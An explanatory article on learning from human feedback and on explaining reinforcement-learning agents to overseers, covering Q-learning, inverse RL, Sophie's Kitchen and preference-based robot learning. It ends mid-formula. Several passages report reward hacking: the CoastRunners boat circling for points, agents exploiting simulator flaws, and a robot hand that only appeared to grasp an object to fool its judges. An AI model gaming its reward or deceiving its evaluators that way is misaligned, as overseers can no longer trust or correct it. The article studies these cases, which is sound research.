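# Learning from human preferences, and explaining reinforcement-learning agents to the people who oversee them

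## Why people judge agents instead of writing their goals, and what an explanation adds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. It has produced programs that beat people at board games and video games, and companies use it to train chatbots. Normally, a designer writes the rule that determines the reward. Many goals are hard to express this way, so since the 2000s researchers have also let people judge the program's behaviour instead. In a second body of research, researchers try to show those people why the program acts as it does, because someone who sees only its behaviour can miss something important.

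### Actions, rewards and returns

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and gets back a new observation and a number called the reward. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes, and the reward function is the rule that assigns rewards. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in one run, and the return is the total reward along it. Training changes the policy to raise the agent's expected return.

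Take a robot that carries coffee from an office kitchen to a desk. Its designer awards 10 points for reaching the desk and subtracts 1 point for every move, to discourage dawdling. The route across the open office takes four moves, for a return of 10 − 4 = 6. The route round by the corridor takes six moves, for a return of 4. An agent that maximises return will cross the office. Most algorithms also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number a little below 1, which makes the return

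r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9 the two routes are worth about 3.9 and 1.2, and the shorter one still wins.

The robot has to discover these totals. One common algorithm, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The agent corrects the estimate after every move, by a rule that Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives as

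Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose every estimate starts at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 1. The first time the robot moves up to the desk, it receives a reward of 10 − 1 = 9, and the estimate for that move rises to 4.5. On the next run, the estimate for the move before it also rises, because that move now leads to a situation worth 4.5. Over many runs, the reward for arriving raises the estimates for earlier and earlier moves, back to the kitchen door.

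For an office this small, the estimates fit in a table that anyone can read. An agent that learns from camera images needs a neural network instead of a table, and even its designer cannot easily find out why one action scored higher than another.

### When the written reward is wrong

The coffee robot's reward doesn't account for people, so if there is a meeting in the open office, the best policy under that reward is to roll through it. The designer could subtract points for interrupting meetings, spilling coffee and blocking the fire door, but each penalty needs a weight, and the weights trade off against each other. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a busy motorway. A designer might award +1 for an action that narrows the difference in speed with the neighbouring car and −1 for one that widens it. This reward leaves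 out how much room to keep in front and behind, which takes further tuning.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known failure of a written reward, which happened in a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. Most players think the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games. Their agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, timing its turns to hit each one as it came back. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

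The agent optimised its score successfully, since circling earned more than finishing. The fault lay in the score, which had seemed a fair measure because people who play the game try to finish and earn points as they progress. This problem is usually called reward hacking, and Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that designers often make it more likely while trying to help. A reward that comes only at the finish is hard to learn from, so designers add smaller rewards for things that usually accompany success. The agent may then collect those rewards and never succeed. Other agents have quit a game early to escape negative rewards, or exploited flaws in the simulator.

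### Showing, rating and comparing

OpenAI proposed remedies that included demonstrations and human feedback. Its researchers thought a very small amount of feedback might have been enough to stop the circling.

In a demonstration, the person performs the task. The agent can imitate the person, but imitation gives it little guidance when the situation changes. In inverse reinforcement learning, the algorithm looks for a reward function under which the person's behaviour is optimal, and the agent then trains on that reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set this out as a formal problem. The extra step is worthwhile because rewards carry over to new situations better than policies do. For example, a memorised route for bringing coffee to a desk is useless once the desk moves, but the goal of getting the coffee there without disturbing anyone still applies.

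To make the search manageable, researchers often describe each situation by a few measurable features φ, such as speed or distance to the next car, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ

Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applied this form to tasks like driving, in which people balance several wishes but cannot state the exact trade-off. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's expected return depends only on the weights and on how much of each feature the policy accumulates. An agent that accumulates as much of each feature as the expert therefore performs equally well, whatever the true weights are. Arora and Doshi recount an early success in which researchers inferred a helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward to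 teach a real remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

The inference is still unreliable because many reward functions fit the same demonstrations, including one that gives zero everywhere and so makes every policy equally good. A colleague who carries the coffee round by the corridor may be avoiding the meeting or the noise, or she may like the walk. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out a second difficulty: any such algorithm must assume how people turn preferences into actions, and the real relationship is too complicated for a simple model to capture. They derive exactly how far a demonstrator may depart from the standard assumptions before the inferred reward goes wrong.

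Demonstrations also require a person who can do the task well. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that an agent trained this way struggles to do better than its teacher, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

Rating requires less skill. The person watches one behaviour and marks it good or bad, or gives it a number. They need to keep a steady standard, which is hard because a lone rating has no reference point. Someone may rate a robot that spills half the coffee "good" after a morning of watching it spill all of it, and "bad" a week later. Algorithm designers have also disagreed about what a rating means. TAMER, an early system for learning from human ratings, treats a rating as an estimate of an action's long-run worth, while COACH, a later system, treats it as a judgement relative to what the agent currently does.

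In a comparison, a person sees two behaviours and picks the better one. An algorithm fits a reward model, a learned estimate of the reward function, so that the preferred behaviours get higher total reward, and the agent trains on the model's output. OpenAI and DeepMind scaled up this method in 2017, using short video clips. The person can judge each behaviour against the other, and Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that comparisons are generally easier to give than ratings and suffer less from bias and inconsistency.

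Each answer carries very little information, so the reward model can attribute people's preferences to the wrong cause. If the coffee runs that people preferred all passed a window, the model may learn to reward passing a window. The two behaviours must also be similar enough to compare, and someone has to decide how long the clips should be. A whole run gives the judge context but doesn't show which moment led to the judgment. Judging single moves makes that clear, but it takes a lot of tedious work.

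### What an explanation can be about

Oversight means judging an agent's behaviour, correcting it, and approving or stopping it. The person who does this is the overseer. When an agent learns from ratings or comparisons, its overseer's mistakes directly affect its training. Kaufmann and colleagues record the objection that an agent may learn to exploit errors in human judgement. In 2017, a simulated robot hand did this by only appearing to grasp an object.

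Explanations matter more when an agent's behaviour looks right than in cases like the boat in the lagoon, where anyone watching for a minute would have seen the problem. Here, an explanation means information beyond the behaviour itself about why the agent acts as it does or what it will do next. It can concern a single action, the whole policy, or the reward the agent has learned.

Suppose the coffee robot turns left at the meeting room and its overseer wants to know why. A saliency map, which marks the parts of the input that most affect the agent's output, might highlight the open door. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) explain in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* that such a map covers only one situation and does not compare the chosen action with the alternatives or their expected rewards, and that working out the agent's whole strategy from many such maps would be very cumbersome.

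An explanation of the policy describes what the robot does in general, for instance that it takes the corridor whenever the office is occupied. Saulières, who surveys more than 250 papers, separates policies that are readable by design, such as rule sets or decision trees, from explanations that researchers construct after training. The latter include simple models that imitate an opaque agent and selections of its most important moments. They help an overseer predict what the agent will do, but may not explain why it made a particular turn.

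The agent is trained to increase the learned reward. If the coffee robot's reward model subtracts 5 points for every person disturbed and nothing for spilt coffee, someone who can read the model will see the gap before the robot spills any. Similarly, anyone who read the scoring rule of CoastRunners would have seen that finishing earned nothing. But the overseer would still have to look at what the agent does, because a policy can fail to achieve a high reward or pick up habits that the reward doesn't encourage.

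All of this assumes that the explanation is true. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually drives the agent's choices, rather than just sounding plausible. Retzlaff and colleagues call this fidelity and describe ways to measure it. One is to delete a feature from the input and check whether the output changes as much as the explanation's score for that feature implies. If the explanation is itself a small model of the agent, researchers can measure how much its outputs differ from the agent's.

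An overseer can't tell whether an explanation is true just by reading it. The explanation that a robot avoids meetings is equally convincing if the robot is actually responding to the glow of the projector. Retzlaff and colleagues warn that summaries of a policy can simplify it so much that they misrepresent it, and that saliency maps can create false trust, partly because viewers see in them what they already expected. Faithfulness isn't enough either, since a printout of every number in the network would be faithful but wouldn't help an overseer understand the agent. Researchers therefore also test people's mental models, or their understanding of how the agent works, by asking them to predict what it will do.

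### Who needs to know what

How much an overseer needs to know depends on the decision they have to make. Retzlaff and colleagues divide an agent's life cycle into four phases (development, learning, evaluation and deployment) and follow a forestry robot through them.

During development, a machine-learning specialist defines the situations, the actions and the reward, and needs to see how those choices affect what the agent learns and how one version differs from the next. Explanations can be detailed and slow at this stage. A wrongly specified reward could leave the forestry robot unable to navigate. The survey recommends that forestry experts check the reward too, because explanations will not expose every error.

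In the learning phase, the teacher is often one of those experts, who knows the forest but not the algorithm. To give useful feedback, the teacher needs to be told quickly and in ordinary language what the robot perceives, what it has learned so far and where it is unsure. The robot's behaviour can convey some of this, for instance if it slows down when it is uncertain. The survey also cites Habibian and colleagues (2021), who found that people preferred a robot whose questions revealed what it had learned, and thought those questions were easier to answer. However, feedback is most needed when the network is only half-trained, and at that stage it may not yet behave coherently enough for any explanation of it to make sense.

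Evaluation ends in a decision to release the agent, train it further or redefine the problem. Good test results can mislead evaluators. The survey gives the example of an image classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise a hospital's marker. Evaluators need an explanation of the whole policy so that an expert in the field can judge whether it makes sense, but that explanation can be too long to inspect. A person can inspect ten blocks of code that describe a policy, but hardly a hundred.

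While an agent is running, its users mostly need to know what it is about to do and whether it is confident. Speed matters more than depth, because if a self-driving car's explanation arrives several seconds late, the moment to intervene has passed. A display of the planned path or a warning light may be more useful than a reason for the action, and users should be able to turn explanations off when they are distracting.

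Retzlaff and colleagues call explainability critical to the success of reinforcement learning in the real world. Much of their case rests on what people ought to need, and they concede that most research on explanations follows the researchers' own idea of a good one. Experiments are needed to find out whether knowing why an agent acts helps people judge and correct it better than they could by watching it alone. A fair test shows two groups the same behaviour and gives only one group the explanation. It then measures how well each group can predict the agent's next action, find its fault, or give feedback that trains a better policy, rather than whether people liked the explanation.

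## Sophie's Kitchen: a learner that showed its teachers where it was unsure

In the mid-2000s Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, who studied robots at the MIT Media Lab, ran an early comparison of this kind. They had ordinary people train a simulated cook called Sophie by reward and punishment, first to learn how people teach a program, and then to find out whether people teach better when the program shows them where it is unsure. Sophie showed this simply by looking, before it acted, at the objects it might use next.

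### The game and the algorithm

Sophie is a cartoon figure standing between a shelf, a table and an oven. Flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a baking tray start on the shelf. Sophie can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down or use it on another object, and can hold only one thing at a time. To bake a cake, it has to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, transfer the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. One successful sequence given in Thomaz's doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), takes 28 moves. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt and send Sophie back to the start.

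Sophie learns by Q-learning, like the coffee robot. The kitchen has about 10,000 possible situations with two to seven actions in each, so the estimates fit in a table. At each step Sophie picks at random among the actions with the highest or nearly highest estimates, carries it out, and waits briefly for a reward. The game subtracts 1 point for a disaster and 0.04 for every situation short of a finished cake. A person gives the other rewards, which can be any value from −1 to 1, by dragging the mouse up for praise or down for blame.

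That number enters the update rule as r, as if the kitchen had produced it. Thomaz used a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.75. If a player gives a reward of 1 the first time Sophie picks up the bowl, the estimate for that move rises from 0 to 0.3, ignoring the small deduction. Rewards along the way matter a great deal because, with this discount factor, a reward of 1 that arrives 27 moves later is worth less than a thousandth at the first move. The reward for a finished cake would therefore barely affect Sophie's early choices.

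The player can't see the table. A higher estimate changes Sophie's behaviour only when the same situation recurs, which can take a very long time, as Thomaz and Breazeal point out in *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (an early article with the same title as the thesis). The algorithm also assumes that every reward is feedback on what Sophie has just done.

### How people used the rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had 18 people play the first version in the laboratory. They told the players that they could give feedback but could not tell Sophie what to do. Players trained Sophie for as long as they liked. The experimenter then tested whether Sophie could bake the cake alone, and paid the players between $5 and $10 depending on how far Sophie got. All but one succeeded. The players rated their experience with machine learning at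 3.7 out of 7 on average, so they were not all beginners. A software error cut four sessions short, so parts of the analysis cover only 13 people.

Players could attach a reward to a particular object by clicking on it. The algorithm treated these rewards like any others, and the researchers included the option only to learn what people meant. If players were judging past actions, as instructed, these rewards should have gone to the object Sophie had just used. For eight of the players, fewer than half of the rewards did. The researchers also looked at rewards that players gave to the empty bowl or tray while it sat on the shelf in front of Sophie. Leaving it there doesn't help make a cake, so a player who rewarded it was presumably asking Sophie to pick it up. Fifteen of the 18 players gave rewards of this kind.

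Q-learning can't use a reward as guidance about what to do next. If Sophie has just put the flour back on the shelf and the player rewards the bowl to mean that it should come next, the algorithm credits the reward to putting back the flour. It is harder to tell how often people use ordinary rewards as guidance, because those rewards don't show what the person was referring to. A button for rewarding objects may itself have encouraged people to give guidance.

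Players also gave more praise than blame. On average, 69.8 per cent of their rewards were positive. Most players already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was doing the right things, so Sophie's progress doesn't explain the imbalance. Some said in interviews that they thought Sophie would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues also suspected that players gave up on blame because Sophie seemed to ignore it. Praise given as encouragement can mislead an algorithm that simply adds up rewards. If a player praises Sophie every time it picks up the bowl, Sophie can collect rewards by repeatedly putting the bowl down and picking it up again, much as the boat did by circling the lagoon.

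The third finding concerns players' mental models. Rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected people to tire and give fewer as the session went on. The average over the whole session was 0.77. Players explained that at some point they had realised their rewards were working, even though Sophie didn't react at once. Many described Sophie as learning in stages, with large, sudden improvements. That is a good description of Q-learning, whose progress often shows only when the agent starts again after a failure. Many players also tried the object rewards, correctly decided that they made no difference, and stopped using them.

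So people can work out quite a lot about a learning algorithm by watching it. But this took the players part of the training session, and Q-learning benefits more from early rewards. They gave the most feedback after the period when it would have helped most.

### Letting people point

Thomaz next gave players a proper way to direct Sophie. They could right-click an object to draw a yellow square around it, and Sophie waited 1.5 seconds before each action for a square to appear. If one did, Sophie chose at random among the actions involving that object; otherwise it chose from the table as before. Rewards still arrived after the action and updated the estimates.

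She first tested this by training 20 agents herself on a simplified task that left out the stirring. She rewarded or punished every action, and for half of the agents she also pointed to the right object at every opportunity. Pointing cut the number of actions needed to learn the task by 39 per cent. That was a best case from one expert following a strict routine, so she then compared ordinary players with and without the yellow square. Their agents needed 55 per cent fewer actions when players could point.

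| Average per agent | Expert, rewards only | Expert, with pointing | Players, rewards only | Players, with pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions needed to learn | 151.5 | 92.6 | 816.4 | 368 |
| Attempts needed to learn | 6.4 | 4.5 | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Failed attempts | 4.4 | 2.3 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Different situations visited | 43.5 | 25.9 | 124.4 | 62.7 |

Pointing could be expected to help, because it rules out most of the wrong actions before Sophie can try them. The size of the gain still matters, because players knew all along which object should come next but couldn't convey this through rewards alone in a form the algorithm could use. However, the table counts actions rather than the player's time, and every pointed action requires an extra click.

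Pointing at every step also wastes effort. If one action already has a much higher estimate than the rest, Sophie will probably choose it anyway, and the player's help adds little. Help is more useful when several actions are nearly tied, because Sophie's choice is then close to random. A player who could tell these situations apart would know when to help.

### Looking before acting

Sophie's gaze was meant to show players which actions it was choosing between. During the pause before each action, the program finds the actions with the highest or nearly highest estimates, and Sophie looks at the object of each one for a second. Suppose Sophie is facing the shelf, and picking up the flour, the eggs and the bowl all have about the same estimate. Sophie looks at each in turn, for three seconds in all. Once picking up the bowl has a clearly higher estimate, Sophie glances only at the bowl before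 acting. Players can also tell from the length of the pause roughly how many actions Sophie is considering. Thomaz and Breazeal took the idea from research on child development, which suggested that people read gaze and hesitation without instruction.

Thomaz put this version on the web and collected data from more than 75 players. The gaze comparison covers 53 of them, judging by the degrees of freedom she reports. Both groups could give rewards and point at objects, but only one group saw Sophie look around. For the other group, Sophie paused for the same length of time before every action.

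In the web version, Sophie never had more than five actions to choose from. Thomaz counted three or more near-tied actions as high uncertainty and three or fewer as low. Without the gaze, players gave 36 per cent of their guidance when uncertainty was high and 85 per cent when it was low. With the gaze, the shares were 48 and 79 per cent. Each pair adds up to more than 100 per cent because moments with exactly three near-tied actions count as both high and low. With that overlap removed, the share given when Sophie had four or five near-tied actions rose from about 15 to 21 per cent, and the share given when she had one or two fell from about 64 to 52 per cent.

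The gaze therefore led people to give more of their help when Sophie needed it, though about half of the help still came when there was little to decide. The evidence is fairly weak. Thomaz used one-sided tests, which can detect a change only in the predicted direction, and got p-values of 0.015 and 0.027. A two-sided test would raise the second to about 0.054, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

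It is also unclear how much of the effect came from what people learned from Sophie's gaze, because Sophie paused longer when it had more options, which gave players more time to click at those moments. A version in which Sophie stared straight ahead for the same varying length of time would have separated the two explanations. The measure is also a share of each player's guidance, so it depends partly on how often Sophie was uncertain. Finally, the comparison covers only the timing of guidance, so it doesn't show how much faster Sophie learned as a result. Better-timed pointing probably speeds up learning, given how much pointing helped in the earlier experiment.

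Even so, a few extra lines of code probably made people better teachers, and players could benefit without learning anything about Q-learning. Few explanations are so easy to add or to make faithful. The program computed the gaze from the same table it used to choose actions, so the gaze was very unlikely to misrepresent which actions the program was choosing between.

Players can misread this signal even when it accurately reflects Sophie's estimates. Near-ties show how close the estimates are, but not how much Sophie has learned. If an early reward happens to raise the estimate for a bad action, Sophie will look at one object and act quickly, and a player may mistake this for competence. A smaller problem was that Sophie gave no sign when it was considering a left or right turn, because turning involves no object.

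A learner's signals can also influence people when it isn't actually learning. Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues (2014), in *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, asked 59 adults to teach a humanoid robot everyday actions, such as hanging up a phone. Depending on the group, the robot's gaze followed the action as if it understood, moved at random, or stayed fixed. The robot then repeated the action in a way the researchers had chosen beforehand, which stayed the same however often the person demonstrated. Participants believed it was trying to copy them, and Vollmer and colleagues report that its feedback strongly shaped their demonstrations. People adapt to what a learner appears to understand, so a misleading signal could make their teaching worse.

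### A robot that asked questions

The player had to decide how to respond to Sophie's gaze. A more direct approach is active learning, in which the learner chooses the example it most needs and asks about it. Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz argued in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots* (2010) that asking is also a kind of explanation, because each question shows what the learner is still unsure about.

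Their robot, Simon, learned the names of simple pictures that people made by placing one paper shape above another. A small circle above a large one was a "snowman", for example. The shapes came in four colours, three forms and two sizes, which gives 552 possible pairs. Simon kept a list of all the rules that fitted the examples so far, and asked about a pair that those rules disagreed on most.

A simpler case with single shapes shows why this is efficient. If the teacher's first example is a small red circle, seven rules fit: the name could require red, small or circle, any two of these, or all three. Simon might then ask about a small green circle. If the answer is no, only the four rules that require red remain, and if it is yes, only the other three do. Either answer removes about half the possibilities.

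Simon couldn't speak, so it asked with gestures. It pointed at the piece it wanted to replace, looked towards a group of shapes of the right form and size, and lit up its ears in the colour it wanted. In a pilot study, seven people taught this version and two others taught a version that asked no questions. Five of the seven misunderstood the gestures, and some took red ears as a sign of anger.

The two people who understood Simon's questions taught most accurately, scoring about 94 per cent in 20 minutes on average. The two who got no questions scored about 80 per cent in 25 minutes, and the five who misread the gestures scored about 71 per cent in 32 minutes. Nearly 30 per cent of the examples from those five gave Simon no new information, compared with 16 per cent from the people who got no questions. Chao and colleagues suggest that the gestures kept people from working through the possibilities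 systematically, partly because Simon seemed to be keeping track for them. None of these differences is statistically significant. The researchers also grouped the seven teachers who got questions only afterwards, by whether they had understood them, and people who can decode a robot's gestures may be better teachers anyway. Still, the pilot makes it plausible that an explanation people misunderstand is worse than no explanation.

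Both people who understood Simon's questions wanted more control over the lesson. One answered everything Simon asked and taught all four pictures perfectly, but he became sceptical when the questions stopped and sometimes added examples of his own just in case. About 12 per cent of his examples were unnecessary. The other thought Simon's questions were inefficient because they changed only one piece at a time. He said he wanted to "disobey" and sometimes gave in out of pity. The two people whose robot never asked anything wished that it would, or that they could find out what it didn't understand.

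## Ranking robot behaviours: the first systems that learned from comparisons

Sophie's teachers knew how to bake a cake, so they could reward each correct step or point to the next ingredient. People who train a robot swarm, a large group of small, cheap robots that do a job together, may know what the group should achieve but often don't know what any one robot should do to help. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, asked the teacher only to watch robots behave in different ways and say which way is better.

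### Why swarms needed comparisons

To write a reward for one robot in a swarm, the designer would have to know how its actions contribute to the group's success. Akrour and colleagues compare this to designing an ant's behaviour so that the colony does its job. Someone demonstrating the behaviour would need the same knowledge, and a person can't easily act as a small machine with two motors and short-range sensors. Simulators don't help much either, because the computation needed to simulate a swarm grows faster than the number of robots, and small manufacturing differences make each real robot behave a little differently from the simulated one.

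Their method repeats four steps. First, the robot runs a policy while a person watches. The person then ranks this run against all the earlier ones. Next, an algorithm fits a score to the ranking, so that runs the person ranked higher get higher scores. Finally, the robot tries out variations of its best policy on its own and uses the score to pick the most promising one to show next. This saves the person's time, because the robot can discard poor policies without showing them. Akrour and colleagues thought a practical method could ask for between a few dozen and a couple of hundred judgements.

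Most random policies do so little that nobody could rank them, so for the first two policies the algorithm picks one that encounters many different situations and another that encounters situations as different as possible from those.

### Turning a run into a score

Each policy in these experiments is a small neural network with 121 adjustable numbers. The score is based on what the robot did. Fitting it directly to the network's numbers would be simplest, but a tiny change in them can transform the robot's behaviour. For example, a slightly stronger tendency to turn left at an obstacle may send the robot to the other end of the arena.

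The robot has eight infrared sensors and two motors, so its log contains ten numbers for every time step. The algorithm groups these readings into what Akrour and colleagues call sensori-motor states. A reading becomes a new state if it differs from every state found so far by more than a fixed tolerance. A histogram then records the share of the run that the robot spent in each state. If a robot spends 1,000 of its 2,000 steps crossing open floor, 600 following a wall and 400 stuck in a corner, its histogram is μ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

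Nobody has to tell the robot what a wall is or how far away the target is. However, the histogram loses the order of events and can't distinguish between two places that produce the same sensor readings.

The score is a weighted sum of the entries in the histogram:

J(μ) = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … = w·μ

Inverse reinforcement learning often uses the same form, but here the features come from the robot's own log and the weights come from the ranking. The algorithm finds them by solving this problem:

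minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢⱼ

subject to w·μᵢ − w·μⱼ ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ and ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0, for every pair in which the person ranked run i above run j.

The constraint requires the better run to score at least 1 point more than the worse one. The choice of 1 only fixes the scale, because doubling every weight would double every gap. The slack, ξᵢⱼ, is the amount by which a pair falls short of that gap. If the slack is above 1, the score ranks the two runs in the wrong order, which may be unavoidable when a person's judgements conflict. The constant C determines how heavily the objective penalises these shortfalls. The remaining term, ½‖w‖², is half the sum of the squared weights. It keeps the weights small, so a state gets a large weight only if the ranking requires one.

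This technique, the ranking support vector machine, already existed in other areas of machine learning. It turns each pair of runs in a ranking into a constraint, so a ranking of ten runs supplies 45 constraints.

### A worked example on a river

Akrour and colleagues analysed their method on a toy problem in which a robot starts at state 1 in a row of numbered states and should swim as far right as possible. Under any policy, the robot goes right until it reaches a state where it turns back, so the histogram can be simplified to a 1 for every state reached and a 0 for every other state.

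Suppose the person has seen three policies, which reached states 2, 4 and 7, and ranked them higher the further they got. The policies that reached states 2 and 4 differ only in states 3 and 4, so the constraint for that pair is w₃ + w₄ ≥ 1. The sum of squared weights is smallest when each of these states gets a weight of 1/2. The sum is then 1/2, compared with 1 if one state had all the weight. In the same way, the constraint w₅ + w₆ + w₇ ≥ 1 gives states 5 to 7 a weight of 1/3 each. States 1 and 2 get no weight because all three policies reached them, and states beyond 7 get none because no policy reached them. The three policies therefore score 0, 1 and 2.

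The score now applies to policies the person hasn't seen. One that reaches state 6 scores 1⅔, between the second and third policies. But a policy that reaches state 8 scores 2, the same as one that stops at 7, so the score gives the robot no reason to go further.

To fix this, the algorithm adds a bonus for visiting different states from earlier policies. An exact repeat of an earlier policy gets a bonus of −1, while a policy that reaches state 8 gets about −0.80, so it ranks higher. Akrour and colleagues proved that this keeps the robot moving along the river. In a river of N states, each random variation of the best policy has a chance of at least 1/(eN) of going exactly one step further, where e is about 2.72. Once such a policy appears, the algorithm selects it for the next demonstration, provided the bonus's weight isn't too large.

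The weights also show how much the score values each state. After the third demonstration, states 3 and 4 count for more than states 5, 6 and 7. This describes the score accurately, but it doesn't mean that the person cares more about state 4 than state 7. The weights differ only because the policies the person happened to see were closer together at that end of the river. They also change during training, and a state that looked valuable early on may lose its weight once better policies appear. Later researchers designed reward models specifically for people to read.

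### The maze and the two robots

In the main experiment, a robot had 2,000 steps to cross a maze that would have taken about 1,000 with a known route. Its sensors reached only 6 centimetres, so they gave the same readings everywhere away from the walls. The "expert" was a program that preferred whichever policy got closer to the goal or reached it sooner, and declared a tie when the difference was small.

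On average over 41 repetitions, the robot reached the goal after showing the expert 39 policies. It took 140 when the expert judged the variations directly, without the learned score. Fitting the score to the network's 121 numbers instead of the histogram did no better than the expert alone, which supports scoring behaviour.

The second task was closer to swarm robotics. Two robots with the same policy had to explore an arena while staying near each other, although their sensors could barely distinguish another robot from an obstacle. The simulated expert counted the floor tiles that either robot explored while the two were close together. The learned score cut the number of judgements about tenfold.

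The large savings apply only to the expert's time. Between demonstrations in the maze, the robot tested 70 variations by itself, so 39 demonstrations required around 2,600 unwatched runs. That is easy in a simulator, which Akrour and colleagues used so that others could reproduce their experiments, but it would be much harder on the real robots the method was meant for. Each demonstration also requires more than one comparison, because the expert has to rank the new run among all the earlier ones.

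The simulated expert also leaves untested the original argument for comparisons, which concerns goals that nobody can write down. In the two-robot task, the expert counted tiles, and a tile count is itself a written reward. The program also ranked behaviours consistently, whereas a person might get bored or change their mind. The experiments show that a consistent ranking contains enough information to train a robot, but not that people can provide one.

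### Choosing the most useful question

A year later, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) simplified the expert's task to saying whether the new run was better than the best one so far. It also improved the choice of which runs to show the expert.

The earlier algorithm used a single set of weights, but after a few answers many different sets fit equally well. APRIL considers all of them. For each candidate run u, it calculates the expected utility of selection, which is the average, over every set of weights w that fits the answers so far, of

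max(w·u, w·u*)

where u* is the best run so far. The maximum appears because the robot will keep whichever run the expert prefers, so a bad candidate costs one question but doesn't make the robot's best run any worse.

Suppose only two sets of weights remain and are equally likely, and the best run so far scores 5 under both. Candidate A scores 6 under both, so showing it leads to an expected score of 6. Candidate B scores 9 under the first set and 1 under the second. If the first set is right, the expert chooses B and the robot has a run worth 9. If the second is right, the expert rejects B and the robot still has its run worth 5. The expected score is therefore 7, so the algorithm shows B, even though B's average score is 5. This rule encourages exploration without a separate bonus for novelty.

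With hundreds of states, the average over all possible weights takes too long to compute. APRIL instead solves the optimisation problem from the 2011 method twice, once as if the expert had preferred the new run and once as if the expert had rejected it. It then adds together the winning run's scores from the two cases, giving less weight to an answer that would be hard to reconcile with the expert's earlier answers. This shortcut lacks the mathematical guarantees of the exact rule.

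Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on two standard problems. In mountain car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb out. In the cancer task, the agent sets a simulated patient's monthly drug dose for a year. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but is more toxic. They compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which started from an expert's demonstration. That method found an optimal policy after seven rounds on average in mountain car and in the second round in the cancer task. APRIL caught up after 15 rounds in both. An optimiser that didn't learn from the comparisons in this way did not catch up within the rounds tested.

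So 15 yes-or-no answers could make up for the lack of a demonstration, at least on small problems with a simulated expert. It is less clear how much the choice of questions contributed, because Akrour and colleagues compared their rule for choosing questions with random questions only on an artificial ranking problem. The rule did better there, but its advantage shrank as the number of dimensions grew.

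### What happened when people answered

In *Interactive Robot Education* (2013), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag judged the robot's behaviour themselves instead of using a simulated expert, as they had before. They trained a real e-puck, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to drive up to another robot whose lights were on. The robot ran each policy for 80 time steps. A researcher then activated its front sensors to mean "better than the best so far" or its back sensors to mean "worse", and put it back at the start. After five judgements, the robot reached its target in all five repetitions.

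The researchers made the task easier by reducing the camera image to 16 states by hand and giving the robot a table of how its actions led from one state to another. With only 16 weights, they could also see what the robot had learned from each judgement. In one repetition, the person's third judgement favoured a run that had spent much less time at the target. The weight on the state "nothing in sight" then rose above all the others, and the robot's next policy went wrong. It recovered one round later.

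The algorithm could recover because it allowed for mistakes. Let z be the true difference in score between two runs. The algorithm assumes that the person always chooses correctly when z is larger than some threshold δ. Below the threshold, the probability of choosing the better run is

½ + z/(2δ)

which falls to a coin toss when the runs are equally good. The algorithm doesn't know δ, so it averages over the possible values. A single odd answer then makes some weights less likely without ruling them out.

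A separate simulation showed that an expert's accuracy also depends on the learning agent. In a small grid world, Akrour and colleagues varied both how error-prone the simulated expert was and how error-prone the agent assumed it to be. When the agent expected too many mistakes, it learned more slowly and kept showing runs that were hard to tell apart, so the same expert made more mistakes. The expert erred most often in the first few comparisons, because all the runs were still poor.

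### Short runs from the same starting point

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) had the expert compare much shorter runs. Their agent starts twice from the same situation and follows a different policy each time, for as few as ten steps. The expert then chooses the run that is closer to what they want.

Their algorithm has no score for behaviour. It assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind, and it tries to infer that policy directly. For a run ξ and a possible target policy θ, it calculates d(ξ, θ), the average distance between ξ and the runs that θ would produce from the same start. The distance adds up the differences between the two runs' situations and actions, step by step. The probability that the expert prefers run i to run j is then

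P(i preferred to j) = Φ((d(ξⱼ, θ) − d(ξᵢ, θ)) / σ)

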